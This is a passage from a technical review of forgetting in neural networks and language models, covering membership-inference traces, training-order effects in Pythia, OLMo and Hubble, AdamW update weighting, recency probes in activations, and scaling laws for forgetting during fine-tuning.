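w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the set of weights that separates the second half's two classes by the widest margin, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded. Anything the classifier retains from the first half is in the remainder, so the relative effect of what it retains shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the classifier gives the mislabelled example its true label, and its accuracy on the rare example is close to chance. It still gets difficult examples right if the second half contains others from their group.

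Reaching this limit can take far more steps than any practical training run. Suppose the first stage lasts 1,000 steps and its contribution is proportional to log 1,000. If the second stage's contribution follows the same rule, it needs 10³⁰ steps to become ten times as large as the first's. Weight decay, which the theorem leaves out, could erase the old contribution much sooner. The theorems also assume that the groups share no informative inputs. In a deep network, a rare breed shares features such as fur and legs with other animals, so later training can more directly affect what the network has learned about the breed.

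### How long a trace lasts

A network may stop giving an example its original label and still differ measurably from a network that never trained on it. Jagielski and colleagues looked for such differences by comparing models trained on the special examples with controls that never saw them. In one design, they inserted the examples at a single point in ordinary training. In another, they included the examples from the start and removed them at a chosen step, which resembles the change from pretraining to fine-tuning.

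They found forgetting in all three kinds of model they tested:

- They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet and inserted a batch of special images ten times in a row at epoch 50. They then measured the precision of a membership inference test, which is the share of images it identified as training data that really were. Guessing gives 50%. Precision was very high at first and fell to roughly 65% over the next ten epochs, or about 50,000 steps.
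- In the speech model, the exposure of the canaries, already down to 5.6 after 10,000 steps, fell to about 2 over another 40,000.
- They trained a language model with 110 million weights on one pass through a large collection of web text and inserted canaries made of random tokens, with between 1 and 100 copies of each. Exposure reached about 2 and returned to the untrained level of 1 within 10,000 steps. The model had learned very little about these strings, so the test provides little evidence about how a language model loses something it has learned well.

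Repeating examples made their traces last much longer. In the image network, after ten repetitions, precision took roughly 20,000 steps to fall below 70%. Even then, it was higher than it was just 200 steps after a single repetition.

Traces of hard images also lasted longer than those of easy ones. The researchers called a test photograph hard if a fully trained model had a high loss on it. Such an image might show a rare object, be ambiguous or have a wrong label, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. The traces also start at different sizes, because a model already predicts an easy image well and training on it leaves little trace. A hard image can leave a much larger trace, which takes longer to fall below a fixed level even if both traces fade at the same rate.

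The learning rate also affected how long a trace lasted, mainly when the rate changed during training. Traces of images inserted just before the tenfold cut at epoch 60 lasted much longer than usual, because later updates were about a tenth as large. The test could still detect images from epoch 59 with high precision 14,000 steps later. Traces of images inserted just after the cut faded unusually fast, and the rate of forgetting returned to normal about two epochs later. Jagielski and colleagues suspect that the weights are less stable just after a cut. Changing the learning rate for the whole run had little effect, probably because it scaled the update on the inserted image and the later updates equally.

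### Does forgetting require randomness?

Jagielski and colleagues also claim that deterministic training, which has no randomness, does not forget. This claim concerns an observer who knows all the training data and the exact order of the batches. The observer can repeat the training with and without a particular example and check which result matches the model. In their proof, a model estimates the mean of a set of numbers by moving its estimate θ towards each number x in turn:

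θ_new = (1 − 2η) · θ_old + 2η · x

If two runs differ in only one example, each later step multiplies the gap between their estimates by 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. The gap never reaches zero, but with η = 0.01, only about two billionths of it remain after 1,000 steps. Someone with exact copies of both runs could still tell them apart, but the gap would be far too small to matter for any practical use of the estimate, so the result doesn't mean that deterministic training preserves useful knowledge.

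The traces do disappear if the observer doesn't know which random data came later. For the same task, the researchers compared two runs that started from the same estimate and then trained on opposite examples, v and −v. After k more steps on random data, their upper bound on the difference between the two sets of possible results is proportional to

(1/k) · vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

Here Σ describes the spread of the ordinary data. Doubling the number of steps halves the bound, while doubling the size of v quadruples it. In this simple case too, a more extreme example can remain detectable for longer because it initially moves the estimate further.

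A single outlier can have a permanent effect. Jagielski and colleagues constructed an example to show this, using k-means, a method that sorts data points into a fixed number of groups. They gave it data with three natural clusters but allowed only two groups. One early outlier usually determined which clusters the method merged, and later data did not reverse the choice. The researchers did not find such an effect in their large neural networks.

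### How the results fit together

Toneva and colleagues measured whether a network keeps an answer while it continues to train on the example. Maini and colleagues measured how long the original label survives after training on the example stops, and Jagielski and colleagues measured how long the example's effect remains detectable. Applied to the dog photographs, their results suggest the following pattern:

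| Photograph | Flips while it stays in training | Original label after it leaves training | Detectable trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever labelled "dog" | few or none | lasts, because other retrievers support it | small from the start |
| Retriever labelled "cat" | many | disappears quickly | large at first, and may outlast the label |
| Terrier labelled "dog", with nothing similar in later data | probably many | lasts for some time | large at first, and slow to fade |
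| Terrier labelled "dog", with many lambs labelled "sheep" in later data | probably many | may disappear quickly | large at first, and may outlast the label |

A model can retain a trace of a training example after it stops producing the label it learned. In the earlier example, the customer's code still ranked fourth after the model had stopped producing it. In Jagielski and colleagues' image experiment, accuracy on the special images had stopped falling after 20,000 steps, while the precision of the membership test was still about 70%.

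On this evidence, a network does not forget an example quickly just because the example is unusual. It forgets an unusual example quickly when later data push it towards a different answer, but can remember a rare one for much longer when they don't. It may also keep giving the answer it learned for an ordinary example without retaining anything specific about that example, because similar data continue to support the answer.

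There is much less evidence for language models. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on one half of a set of sentences from film reviews and then on the other half. They list ten sentences that it forgot early, all mislabelled, including "Lacks depth" with a positive label. This small test doesn't show what happens to rare sentences with correct labels. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first empirical check of Feldman's theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorising rare examples also helps models combine rare features. Both papers mainly examine the benefits of memorisation rather than how long it lasts.

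None of these language experiments separates rarity from difficulty. The Hubble experiments of 2025 came closer, because the researchers separated frequency from content by randomly assigning the number of copies of each text. But they did not vary whether later text contradicted the inserted texts. A direct test would insert statements to which the model initially assigns equally low probabilities, vary their frequency and the amount of contradictory text separately, and track how well the model retains each statement after its last appearance in training.

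## Does a trained model favour what it saw last?

On average, a language model does slightly better on text from late in its training than on text from early on. In shuffled training, the difference is so small that two studies of the same family of models disagreed about whether the order of the data matters at all. The difference becomes large when a pattern disappears from the data partway through training. However, the model often retains some earlier data better than the very last data, because the learning rate usually falls towards the end of training.

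### Two tests of the Pythia models

Pythia is a set of 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Its developers published the training text and its exact order, so anyone can work out which passages a model trained on at each step. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used this record to test whether models memorise more of the text they see later in training. The researchers expected this because a model has had less time to blend recent information with everything else it has learned.

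Biderman and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model continued with exactly the next 32. They then counted the memorised sequences in each batch of 512 and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant rate. The fit was extremely close for the 12-billion-weight model. They concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation, and that developers can't protect sensitive text by moving it to the start or end of training.

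*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test meant to let a developer prove that someone else's model was built from the developer's own. The test takes a sample of the developer's training sequences, measures the probability that the suspect model gives each one, and checks whether sequences later in the training order tend to have higher probabilities. If the developer shuffled the data and the suspect model has no connection with that training run, any such tendency would be due to chance.

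They applied the test to more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸, meaning that an unrelated model would produce a result that strong at most about once in a hundred million tries. The three weakest Pythia results came from models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. Their loss on pretraining text was between 4.5 and 5.6, versus about 3 for the original models.

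The test also revealed an apparent mistake in Pythia's documentation. One widely used model, with 2.8 billion weights, is labelled as trained on data with near-duplicates removed, but its probabilities followed the order of the version that still contained them (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

### Why one test missed the effect

The effect is weak, and the p-values are tiny because the samples are large. Kuditipudi and colleagues measured the effect with a rank correlation, which is 0 if order and probability are unrelated and 1 if every later sequence has a higher probability than every earlier one. The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. At 0.01, the later of two randomly chosen training sequences has the higher probability in about 503 cases out of 1,000. At 0.1, it does in about 533.

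A correlation's standard error is about 1/√n for a sample of n sequences, so a larger sample makes even a very weak correlation unmistakable. The table shows what happens to a correlation of 0.01:

| Sequences tested | Correlation, in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | about 10⁻²³ |

Most of the variation in probability comes from some text being easier to predict, not from the order of training. The researchers removed much of this variation by subtracting the log probability that an unrelated reference model gave to the same text. The best reference was a model trained on almost the same data in a different order. With a reference, they needed about a tenth as many sequences for a comparable result.

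The Pythia researchers tested every training sequence, so a small sample can't explain why they found no effect. One likely reason is that exact reproduction is less sensitive than probability to small changes. A small change can move a passage from "not memorised" to "memorised" only if it was already close to the boundary, while a rank correlation uses small shifts in all the passages. Some memorised strings may also occur many times in the data, and these count as memorised wherever the test finds them.

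The comparison with a Poisson distribution is also insensitive to a slow trend. If the average number of memorised sequences per batch rose steadily from 4.5 at the start of training to 5.5 at the end, the counts would have a standard deviation of 2.25, compared with 2.24 for a constant rate of 5. This difference would be invisible on the kind of plot Biderman and colleagues used, which shows the overall distribution of counts but not which batch each count came from. Comparing early and late batches directly would have been a better test. Their result rules out a strong effect of order on verbatim memorisation in these models, but it is compatible with the weak effect on probability that the later study found.

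Traces of the training order also last a long time. After its first pass through the data, one OLMo model with 7 billion weights trained on another 544 billion tokens in a new random order. The final model's probabilities still correlated with the order of the first pass, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. In another OLMo model, the correlation was detectable after another 2.3 trillion tokens, though the test needed four times as many query tokens and gave a weaker result. Small models trained on children's stories for up to ten passes kept traces of the order of many, but not all, earlier passes.

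Text seen recently in training also affects what a model writes, but too slightly for a reader to notice. Kuditipudi and colleagues generated text with a Pythia model at step 100,000 and counted how many of the text's eight-token runs also appeared in each training batch. Later batches had more matches, but it took 6.4 million tokens of generated text to reach a typical p-value of 0.002.

### When a pattern stops appearing

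When training data is shuffled randomly, a passage's position is unrelated to its content, so researchers can draw causal conclusions from models that already exist. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to study Pythia. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) reports that Lesci and colleagues found that retention depends on data order and the learning rate, with stable trends across model sizes.

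A stronger test is to control when a text appears in training. Wei and colleagues did this in six of their Hubble runs, using models with 1 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens. Two models were trained on the inserted texts only in the first or second half of the run, and the other four only in one quarter. Each run lasted 48,000 steps, so a text with 256 copies appeared about every 47 steps during its quarter, rather than about every 188 steps when the copies were spread over the whole run.

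The timing had a large effect:

- When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised them by the tests the researchers used.
- In all four quarter runs, memorisation of the most repeated texts rose while they were in the data, peaked when the model had seen all the copies, and then declined. The researchers tracked this with the probability of Wikipedia passages and with the model's preference for the inserted version of a sentence over a paraphrase.
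- When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the final model had memorised more of them than a model that saw the same texts throughout training.

After the first quarter of training, the model trained on about 75 billion more tokens without encountering the texts again. Chang and colleagues estimated a learnability threshold of 13 to 52 billion tokens for a model of similar size, which would roughly predict complete fading. The comparison is loose, because Hubble's batches were half as large and its most repeated texts appeared hundreds of times. Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training, which contradicts the conclusion from Pythia. However, Hubble moved every copy of a text to one part of training, while Pythia's shuffled order could leave copies of the same string in both early and late batches.

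Changing the data late in training can also change a model's behaviour on a very common pattern. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% of training (about 21 billion tokens) for four Pythia models, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The data and its order otherwise stayed the same. On a test of whether models link occupations with stereotypical pronouns, all four became less stereotyped, and the largest went from favouring the stereotypical pronoun to favouring the other one. The researchers didn't try the same change early in training, so the experiment can't show whether late data has more influence than early data. But 21 billion tokens were enough to partly reverse a pattern the models had learned from nearly 300 billion.

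Some evidence conflicts with a steady advantage for later data. Leybzon and Kervadec (2024) found more memorisation early and late in training than midway. If recency were the only influence, memorisation would be lowest at the beginning.

### How an optimiser weights its updates

Part of the effect follows from arithmetic in the optimiser. Developers train most large language models with AdamW, which rescales each gradient and also applies weight decay. At step t, it changes the weights θ like this:

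θ_t = (1 − η_t λ) · θ_(t−1) − η_t · u_t

Here η_t is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and u_t is the rescaled gradient. The existing weights are the sum of the optimiser's earlier updates, so weight decay shrinks all of those updates at each step.

The contribution of a single update follows from applying this rule repeatedly. Update i starts with size η_i · u_i. The next step multiplies it by (1 − η_(i+1) λ), the step after that by (1 − η_(i+2) λ), and so on until the last step, T. Bergsma and colleagues therefore give update i this weight in the final model:

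c_i = η_i λ · (1 − η_(i+1) λ) · (1 − η_(i+2) λ) · … · (1 − η_T λ)

The factor λ at the front is the same for every update, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. It makes the formula match a moving average, in which each new item gets a small weight and the weights of all older items shrink to compensate. A large c_i therefore requires a high learning rate at step i and little shrinkage afterwards.

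Take a run of 100,000 steps with a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and weight decay of 0.1. Each step multiplies the earlier updates by 1 − 0.00003. After 99,999 more steps, the first update keeps

(1 − 0.00003)^99,999 ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

of its original size. It started at the same size as the last update, so it has about 5% of the last one's weight in the final model. An update from halfway through has about 22%. Weight decay alone thus gives recent data an advantage when the learning rate is constant, even if no later update conflicts with an earlier one.

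A useful summary is the timescale of the average, which is 1/(ηλ) steps, or 33,333 steps here. Expressed as a fraction of the run, it is

τ = B / (η λ D)

where D is the total number of training tokens and B is the number in each batch. In the example, τ is one third. If τ is small, the optimiser averages only over a recent stretch of the run. If it is large, weight decay hardly shrinks the early updates, and the weight of each update mainly follows the learning rate at the time.

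### After the learning rate drops

Now suppose the same run lowers its learning rate to a hundredth of its value at step 70,000. Updates after that point start a hundred times smaller. They also shrink the earlier ones much less, by a total of only about 0.9% over the remaining 30,000 steps. The table gives each update's weight as a share of the largest weight in its run:

| Update | Constant learning rate | Hundredfold drop after step 70,000 |
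|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 5% | 12% |
| Step 35,000 | 14% | 35% |
| Step 70,000 | 41% | 100% |
| Step 70,001 | 41% | 1% |
| Step 100,000 | 100% | 1% |

With the learning-rate drop, the last update has about a hundredth of the weight of the update just before the drop, and even the first update has about 12 times the weight of the last. The last 30% of the steps together account for less than 1% of the total weight, so data from the end of this run can have only a small effect on the final model. This is consistent with Jagielski and colleagues' finding that traces of images inserted just before a learning-rate drop lasted unusually long.

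Bergsma and colleagues measured the effect with a training re-evaluation curve. They compute the finished model's loss on every batch it trained on and plot the losses in training order. All the batches come from the same shuffled mixture, so the curve would be flat if the model retained them equally well. General skills learned from the mixture lower the loss on all the batches, so a dip in the curve reflects what the model has kept from the batches at that point. Because the model saw each batch only once in these runs, the dip roughly measures how well it keeps a pattern after a single encounter.

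For a model with 610 million weights whose learning rate dropped a hundredfold at 70% of training, the curve reached its lowest point before the drop and rose afterwards. The model's loss on new batches fell quickly after the drop. A low learning rate evidently helps a model settle on a better general solution, but the model retains little from the batches it sees during that period. Someone who looked only at the ordinary loss curve might wrongly conclude that the end of training is the best time to introduce important data.

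To see what determines the shape of the curve, the researchers examined about 600 curves from models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights. Curves with the same τ had nearly the same shape, even when the batch size, learning rate or strength of weight decay differed. When τ and the number of training tokens per weight were the same, the curve for a model with 3.3 billion weights matched the one for a model with 111 million, even though the larger model used a thousand times as much computation. Large changes to the momentum settings, even removing momentum altogether, made little difference.

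The dip became shallower as the number of training tokens per weight rose. Developers now train many models far beyond the 20 tokens per weight of the shortest runs in this study. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. If the trend continues that far, order should have only a small effect on single passages in such models, whatever the schedule.

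### Where to put the best data

Developers often save their best data for the end of pretraining. Bergsma and colleagues tested whether the re-evaluation curve predicts a better place for it. They trained models with 610 million weights on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a mixture with much more code. In each of ten runs, the code mixture filled a different tenth of training. They repeated this for three learning-rate schedules: the hundredfold drop, a straight-line decline to a tenth of the peak, and a straight-line decline to zero.

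With every schedule, the model had the lowest loss on new code when the code mixture went into the segment where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. For the hundredfold drop, that segment came before the drop. This placement also worked better than spreading the code evenly through the run. With a decline to zero, the curve was lowest shortly before the end, because the last few updates were too small to have much effect.

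The experiment measured performance on new code, so it shows that the timing of training data affects how well a model retains useful skills, not only single passages. However, code made up a tenth of the data, so it was far from rare. The curve also predicts the best position only within one training configuration. When one configuration had a lower re-evaluation loss than another, it did not reliably perform better on new text.

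The weighting could plausibly explain a puzzling result from Meta. Bergsma and colleagues recount that Llama 3's developers tried finishing training on practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks. The model with 8 billion weights improved greatly on them, but the one with 405 billion did not. The larger model's final phase used 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, so it took only about three steps, during which the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero. The model could hardly have retained anything from the practice problems. However, this explanation was proposed after the result was known, and the two models differed in other ways, including how much the larger one had already learned.

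Two other published training recipes agree with the predicted curves. Feng and colleagues (2024) got their best results by introducing better data for the last 40% of training, which matched a wide predicted dip. The developers of the 13-billion-weight OLMo-2 introduced better data for only the last 5.7%, which matched a much narrower dip. Feng and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because they compared several starting points for the better data.

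The team also ran a forward test on a larger model, which had 3.9 billion weights and had finished training on 900 billion tokens. They trained it on another 18 billion tokens, including 1.3 billion with extra mathematics. Placing the mathematics halfway through this extra stage gave better results on mathematical web pages than placing it at the end, at all three learning rates they tried. The differences were small, as expected when the mathematics data made up 0.14% of all training tokens. At the highest learning rate, even the better placement left the model worse than before the extra stage.

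### The second reason early data fade

Weight decay can't fully explain forgetting, because the two-weight model forgets without it. The weights c_i also don't depend on the direction of the updates. An update that the optimiser hasn't shrunk keeps its full weight, even when another update has cancelled it or changed the rest of the network so much that it no longer has the same effect.

Bergsma and colleagues saw this in a run where the learning rate repeatedly rose and fell to zero. The re-evaluation curve dipped when c was high and returned to its starting level when c was zero, as expected. But the early dips were much shallower than c alone predicted. The researchers therefore added a second factor for the position in training:

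predicted loss = 1 − c^p · t^m

Here t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The loss is on a relative scale, where 1 means no better than on unseen text. The exponent p had little effect on the shape, so it was fixed at 0.5. The exponent m controls how much early data fade beyond the effect of weight decay.

In the constant-rate example, an update from halfway through has 22% of the last one's weight, and the square root of 0.22 is 0.47. If m is 1, multiplying 0.47 by 0.5 gives a predicted dip about 24% as deep as the dip at the end. If m is 3, the predicted dip is only 6% as deep. For the run with the hundredfold drop, setting m to 1 gives 0.7 just before the drop and 0.1 at the end, so the model still retains data from before the drop best. It would retain data from the end better only if m were above about 6.5.

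The researchers call this second effect drift. The weights that best fit a batch depend on the rest of the network, which keeps changing after the model has trained on that batch, so an old update can point towards a solution that no longer suits the network. They derived a version of drift from a simplified mathematical model, but the factor t^m is a convenient form fitted to data. They estimated m from small models with 111 million weights and used the result for larger ones, where the correlation between the predicted and measured curves was about 0.98. Predictions of m became less accurate as models grew, explaining 99% of its variation at 111 million weights and 77% at 3.3 billion.

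A comparison of two models with 3.9 billion weights isolates the effect of t^m. Both trained on the same data with the same learning rates, weight decay and batch size, so every update had the same c in both models. One started from random weights and the other from a model that had already trained on 900 billion tokens, so the same batch came at a much later fraction of the second model's total training. Their re-evaluation curves had different shapes, and the formula predicted the difference from t^m alone.

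Hubble's timing runs also suggest that weight decay plays only a minor part. Their learning rate fell along a cosine curve from 0.0004 to 0.00004, and weight decay was 0.1. If the optimiser applied the decay as AdamW does, an update from the middle of the first quarter has about three times the weight c of one from the middle of the last. Wei and colleagues found that the final models kept the last-quarter texts better, whereas c alone would predict the opposite. With m equal to 1, the full formula already predicts the observed order, with a dip about four times as deep for the last quarter as for the first. Interference and drift, rather than weight decay, must have erased most of what those models learned in the first quarter.

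This also limits the advice to put important data before a drop in the learning rate. Hubble's learning rate ended at a tenth of its peak, which was high enough for the model to learn a good deal from the last quarter. When the rate falls to a hundredth of its peak or to zero, the last data have little effect. The best position for a rare pattern is late enough that few later updates can damage what the model learned from it, but early enough that the learning rate is still high enough for the model to learn it.

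### Traces of order inside a model

A model's internal activity can also carry information about when it learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights, on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random string so the model couldn't rely on what it had learned about the person in pretraining. They split the people into six groups and trained on one group after another, with five passes through each.

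Afterwards they asked the model about each string, using a form of question it had not seen during fine-tuning, then recorded the activations of its hidden units and averaged them for each group. When they projected the six averages onto a suitable plane, the points lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. Four separate fine-tuning runs with different strings produced nearly parallel lines.

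Averages can differ even if the groups overlap too much to tell which group a single string belongs to. The researchers therefore trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input, to distinguish strings in the first group from those in the last. On strings not used to train it, the probe was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate, especially the oldest ones. With further fine-tuning, the model itself was about 80% accurate at reporting the stage in which it had learned a string.

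The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models and in a larger Llama model trained with a method that updates only a small set of added weights. It disappeared when the researchers trained on all six groups in mixed order from the start. It did not depend on repetition, since one pass through more distinct examples gave the same probe accuracy as five passes through a comparable data set.

The obvious reading is that the activations record recency, and one test supports it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on one of the earlier groups, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the line. Its position therefore couldn't depend only on when the model first saw it. But other results don't fit a simple record of recency:

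- The amount of training also affected the position. When one group received 15 passes instead of five, it moved further towards the "recent" end. The researchers expect that a long early stage could end up looking more recent than a short later one.
- Training again on one group sometimes reversed the order of the groups that had followed it, even though the model had not trained on those groups again.
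- After the six stages, the researchers trained the model for another 30 passes on all the groups mixed together. Every group was then equally recent, yet the probe could still separate the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy. In a second data set with more natural names, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 60%.

In both data sets, about a third of the probe's advantage over guessing survived the mixed training. The advantage fell in the first few passes and then stayed mostly level, whereas a signal based only on recency should have disappeared. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that training didn't remove the distinction because it doesn't increase the loss. They also considered whether the signal reflects an average over the times of all encounters, but doubt that this fits the level stretch.

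The signal may partly reflect familiarity. The direction in the activations that separated strings the model had trained on from strings it had never seen also put the six groups in the right order. The researchers balanced the groups on several measures, including loss, activation size and the model's confidence, and found that none of them fully explained the signal. Some more general property of well-learned material could still produce much of the pattern.

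The signal also does not establish that the model favours recent information when it answers a question. Each string belonged to one person and had one set of facts, so no question had both an older and a newer answer. To test for this, researchers could train the model on two conflicting facts about the same string at different stages, give both the same amount of training, and measure which answer it favours.

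## How much do language models lose when they are trained further?

When developers train a finished language model on new data, they stop training on all of its pretraining text at once, unless they mix some back in. In experiments, the damage has ranged from a barely measurable rise in loss to test scores no better than guessing, depending on the content of the new data, the length of training and the learning rate.

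### Three kinds of further training

Continual pretraining trains an existing model to predict the next token in a large body of new text, often in a new language or subject. Chen and colleagues say its main risk is that the model loses general abilities. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained eight models on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured their loss on English text and program code before and after. They measured it in nats, which are like bits but based on the natural logarithm. A rise of x nats divides the typical probability of the right token by e^x. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights, the loss rose by 0.63 nats, so the right token typically kept about 53% of its former probability. In a Pythia model with 12 billion weights, the loss rose by 0.10 nats and the right token kept about 90%. Training Qwen on mathematics instead of Korean raised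 its loss on other text by only 0.03 nats, though at a tenth of the learning rate.

Fine-tuning on a single task usually involves much less data. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on 6,400 examples from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell only slightly, from 54.1% to 52.0%, but 32.8% of its answers differed from the ones it had given before.

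Training on a sequence of tasks can do more damage. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models on five writing tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining how sentences relate and writing headlines. They then tested abilities that the tasks did not train. The largest BLOOMZ model they tested, with 7.1 billion weights, fell from 48.8% to 33.1% on reading comprehension and from 33.1% to 25.6% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, because each question has four options. LLaMA-7B fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on the same test.

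A very low score may have causes other than lost knowledge. In the same experiment, the 3.7-billion-weight model mT0 ended at 20.1% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. Its training had evidently changed how it chose among the options as well as what it knew.

### Do larger models forget less?

Two early studies disagreed about whether larger models forget less. In *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) studied ResNets, which process images, and transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Pretrained networks resisted forgetting much better than networks that started from random weights, and this resistance grew with the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data. They concluded that scale and varied pretraining data can reduce forgetting. Luo and colleagues found instead that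 forgetting became more severe as BLOOMZ models grew from 1.1 to 7.1 billion weights.

The studies compared different things. Ramasesh and colleagues included networks with no pretraining, while Luo and colleagues used only models that had already learned general skills, and tested those skills rather than the five new tasks. Luo and colleagues measured forgetting as the percentage fall in accuracy, averaged over the stages of the sequence. This measure favours a model that starts near the guessing level, because its accuracy can't fall much further. On MMLU the smallest BLOOMZ model fell from 27.2% to 23.8% and the largest from 33.1% to 25.6%. Both ended near the 25% expected from guessing, and the larger model fell further because it started higher.

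The reading comprehension results allow a fairer comparison, because all four models finished above the guessing level. These questions also have four options, so subtracting 25 from each score leaves the part that guessing can't explain. The last column gives the share of that part that remained at the end:

| BLOOMZ model | Before | After five tasks | Luo and colleagues' forgetting score | Share of the advantage over guessing that remained |
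|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 36.8% | 27.3% | 18.0% | 19% |
| 1.7 billion | 42.7% | 30.1% | 24.3% | 29% |
| 3 billion | 48.3% | 31.4% | 27.6% | 27% |
| 7.1 billion | 48.8% | 33.1% | 26.8% | 34% |

The smallest model forgot least by their score, but it retained the smallest share after the correction for guessing. The experiment used only one order of tasks and a narrow range of sizes, so neither result establishes a general rule. Still, the results contradict Ramasesh and colleagues less clearly than they first appear to.

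In later measurements, larger models mostly lose less. In Han and colleagues' Korean experiment, the loss of a Pythia model with 160 million weights rose by 1.45 nats, compared with 0.10 nats for the one with 12 billion, at the same learning rate and with the same number of tokens. They doubt that size itself is the reason, because the 40 million tokens amounted to only about one for every 300 weights in the largest model, compared with one for every four in the smallest. When they trained the 6.9-billion-weight model for longer, its loss had risen by 0.24 nats at 40 million tokens and by 0.31 at 160 million. By then it had seen about as many new tokens per weight as the 1.4-billion-weight model in the main experiment, whose loss had risen by 0.47 nats. The remaining gap could come from the smaller model's learning rate, which was about three times as high.

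Models of the same size can also differ widely. Loss rose by 1.14 nats for OLMo-2-1B and by 0.36 for TinyLlama-1.1B, although their learning rates again differed by a factor of three. The largest model in the experiment, Pythia-12B, dates from 2023 and is about a thirtieth of the size of the largest Llama 3, so the trend would have to continue far beyond the sizes tested to apply to the biggest models.

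### Scaling laws for forgetting

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a result from quantities such as model size and amount of data. Kalajdzievski fitted one for forgetting during fine-tuning. He used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a smaller set of added weights, and he varied the number of added weights from about 20 million to 640 million. To measure forgetting, he computed the fine-tuned model's loss on Wikipedia text, using the original model's predictions as the right answers. This loss is above zero before any fine-tuning because the original model's predictions are never completely certain, so only changes in the loss indicate forgetting.

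Forgetting turned out to follow a straight line:

forgetting = s − c · (loss on the fine-tuning data)

For OpenOrca, c was 1.73 and s was 2.05, compared with 1.06 and 3.13 for a set of 100 recent news articles. If fine-tuning lowers the loss on the new data by another 0.1, forgetting therefore rises by 0.17 for OpenOrca and 0.11 for the news. The line explained about 95% of the variation for OpenOrca and 97% for the news. Kalajdzievski concludes that developers can't avoid forgetting by stopping early or training fewer weights, since both reduce forgetting only to the extent that they also reduce learning.

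His second formula predicts forgetting from the number of trained weights P and the number of update steps N. With his constants for OpenOrca, it comes to

forgetting = 0.986 − 0.00347 · [(388,000/P)^0.0351 + (23.6/N)^0.1468]^7.69

With 20 million trained weights, this gives 0.80 after 100 steps and 0.87 after 250. With 640 million, it gives 0.92 after 250 steps, so training 32 times as many weights adds less than the extra 150 steps did.

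The straight line fits other ways of fine-tuning less well. When Kalajdzievski included several methods he hadn't used to fit it, such as training only the top three layers, the line explained just 19% of the variation, while the second formula explained 87%. He also suggests that larger models forget more because they reach a lower loss on the new data. This is a conjecture, since he tested only one base model, but it is a fair objection to comparisons of model size that don't hold the amount of new learning constant.

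Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, did vary the size of the base model. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text and measured the loss on pretraining text afterwards. Their formula is

loss after = loss before + A · D^β / [(1 + B·p) · N]^α + E

Here N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of different tokens in the fine-tuning data, and p is the fraction of pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning. The constants A, B, E, α and β depend on the kind of text. For program code from GitHub, A is 85, B is 1,512, E is 0.05, α is 0.61 and β is 0.33.

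Suppose a developer fine-tunes the smallest model on 30 million tokens of code with no pretraining text mixed in, so p is zero:

- D^β is 30,000,000^0.33, or about 293.
- N^α is 41,000,000^0.61, or about 44,000.
- The middle term is 85 × 293 / 44,000, or about 0.57.
- Adding E gives a predicted rise of 0.62 nats.

For the largest model, N^α is about 358,000 and the predicted rise is 0.12 nats. With a tenth as much code, the predictions fall to 0.31 and 0.08. If the developer replaces 1% of the mixture with pretraining text, the first prediction drops from 0.62 to 0.15. These figures are approximate because rounding an exponent to two decimals can change the middle term by about 10%.

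More fine-tuning data leads to more forgetting here because Bethune and colleagues stopped training each model when its loss on unseen text of the new kind was lowest. With a larger data set, that point comes later, and the weights have moved further by then.

The constant E comes from the change in learning rate. Pretraining ends at a low rate, which lets the model settle, and fine-tuning at a higher rate partly undoes this even if the data don't change. In the largest model, E accounts for 0.05 of the predicted 0.12 nats.

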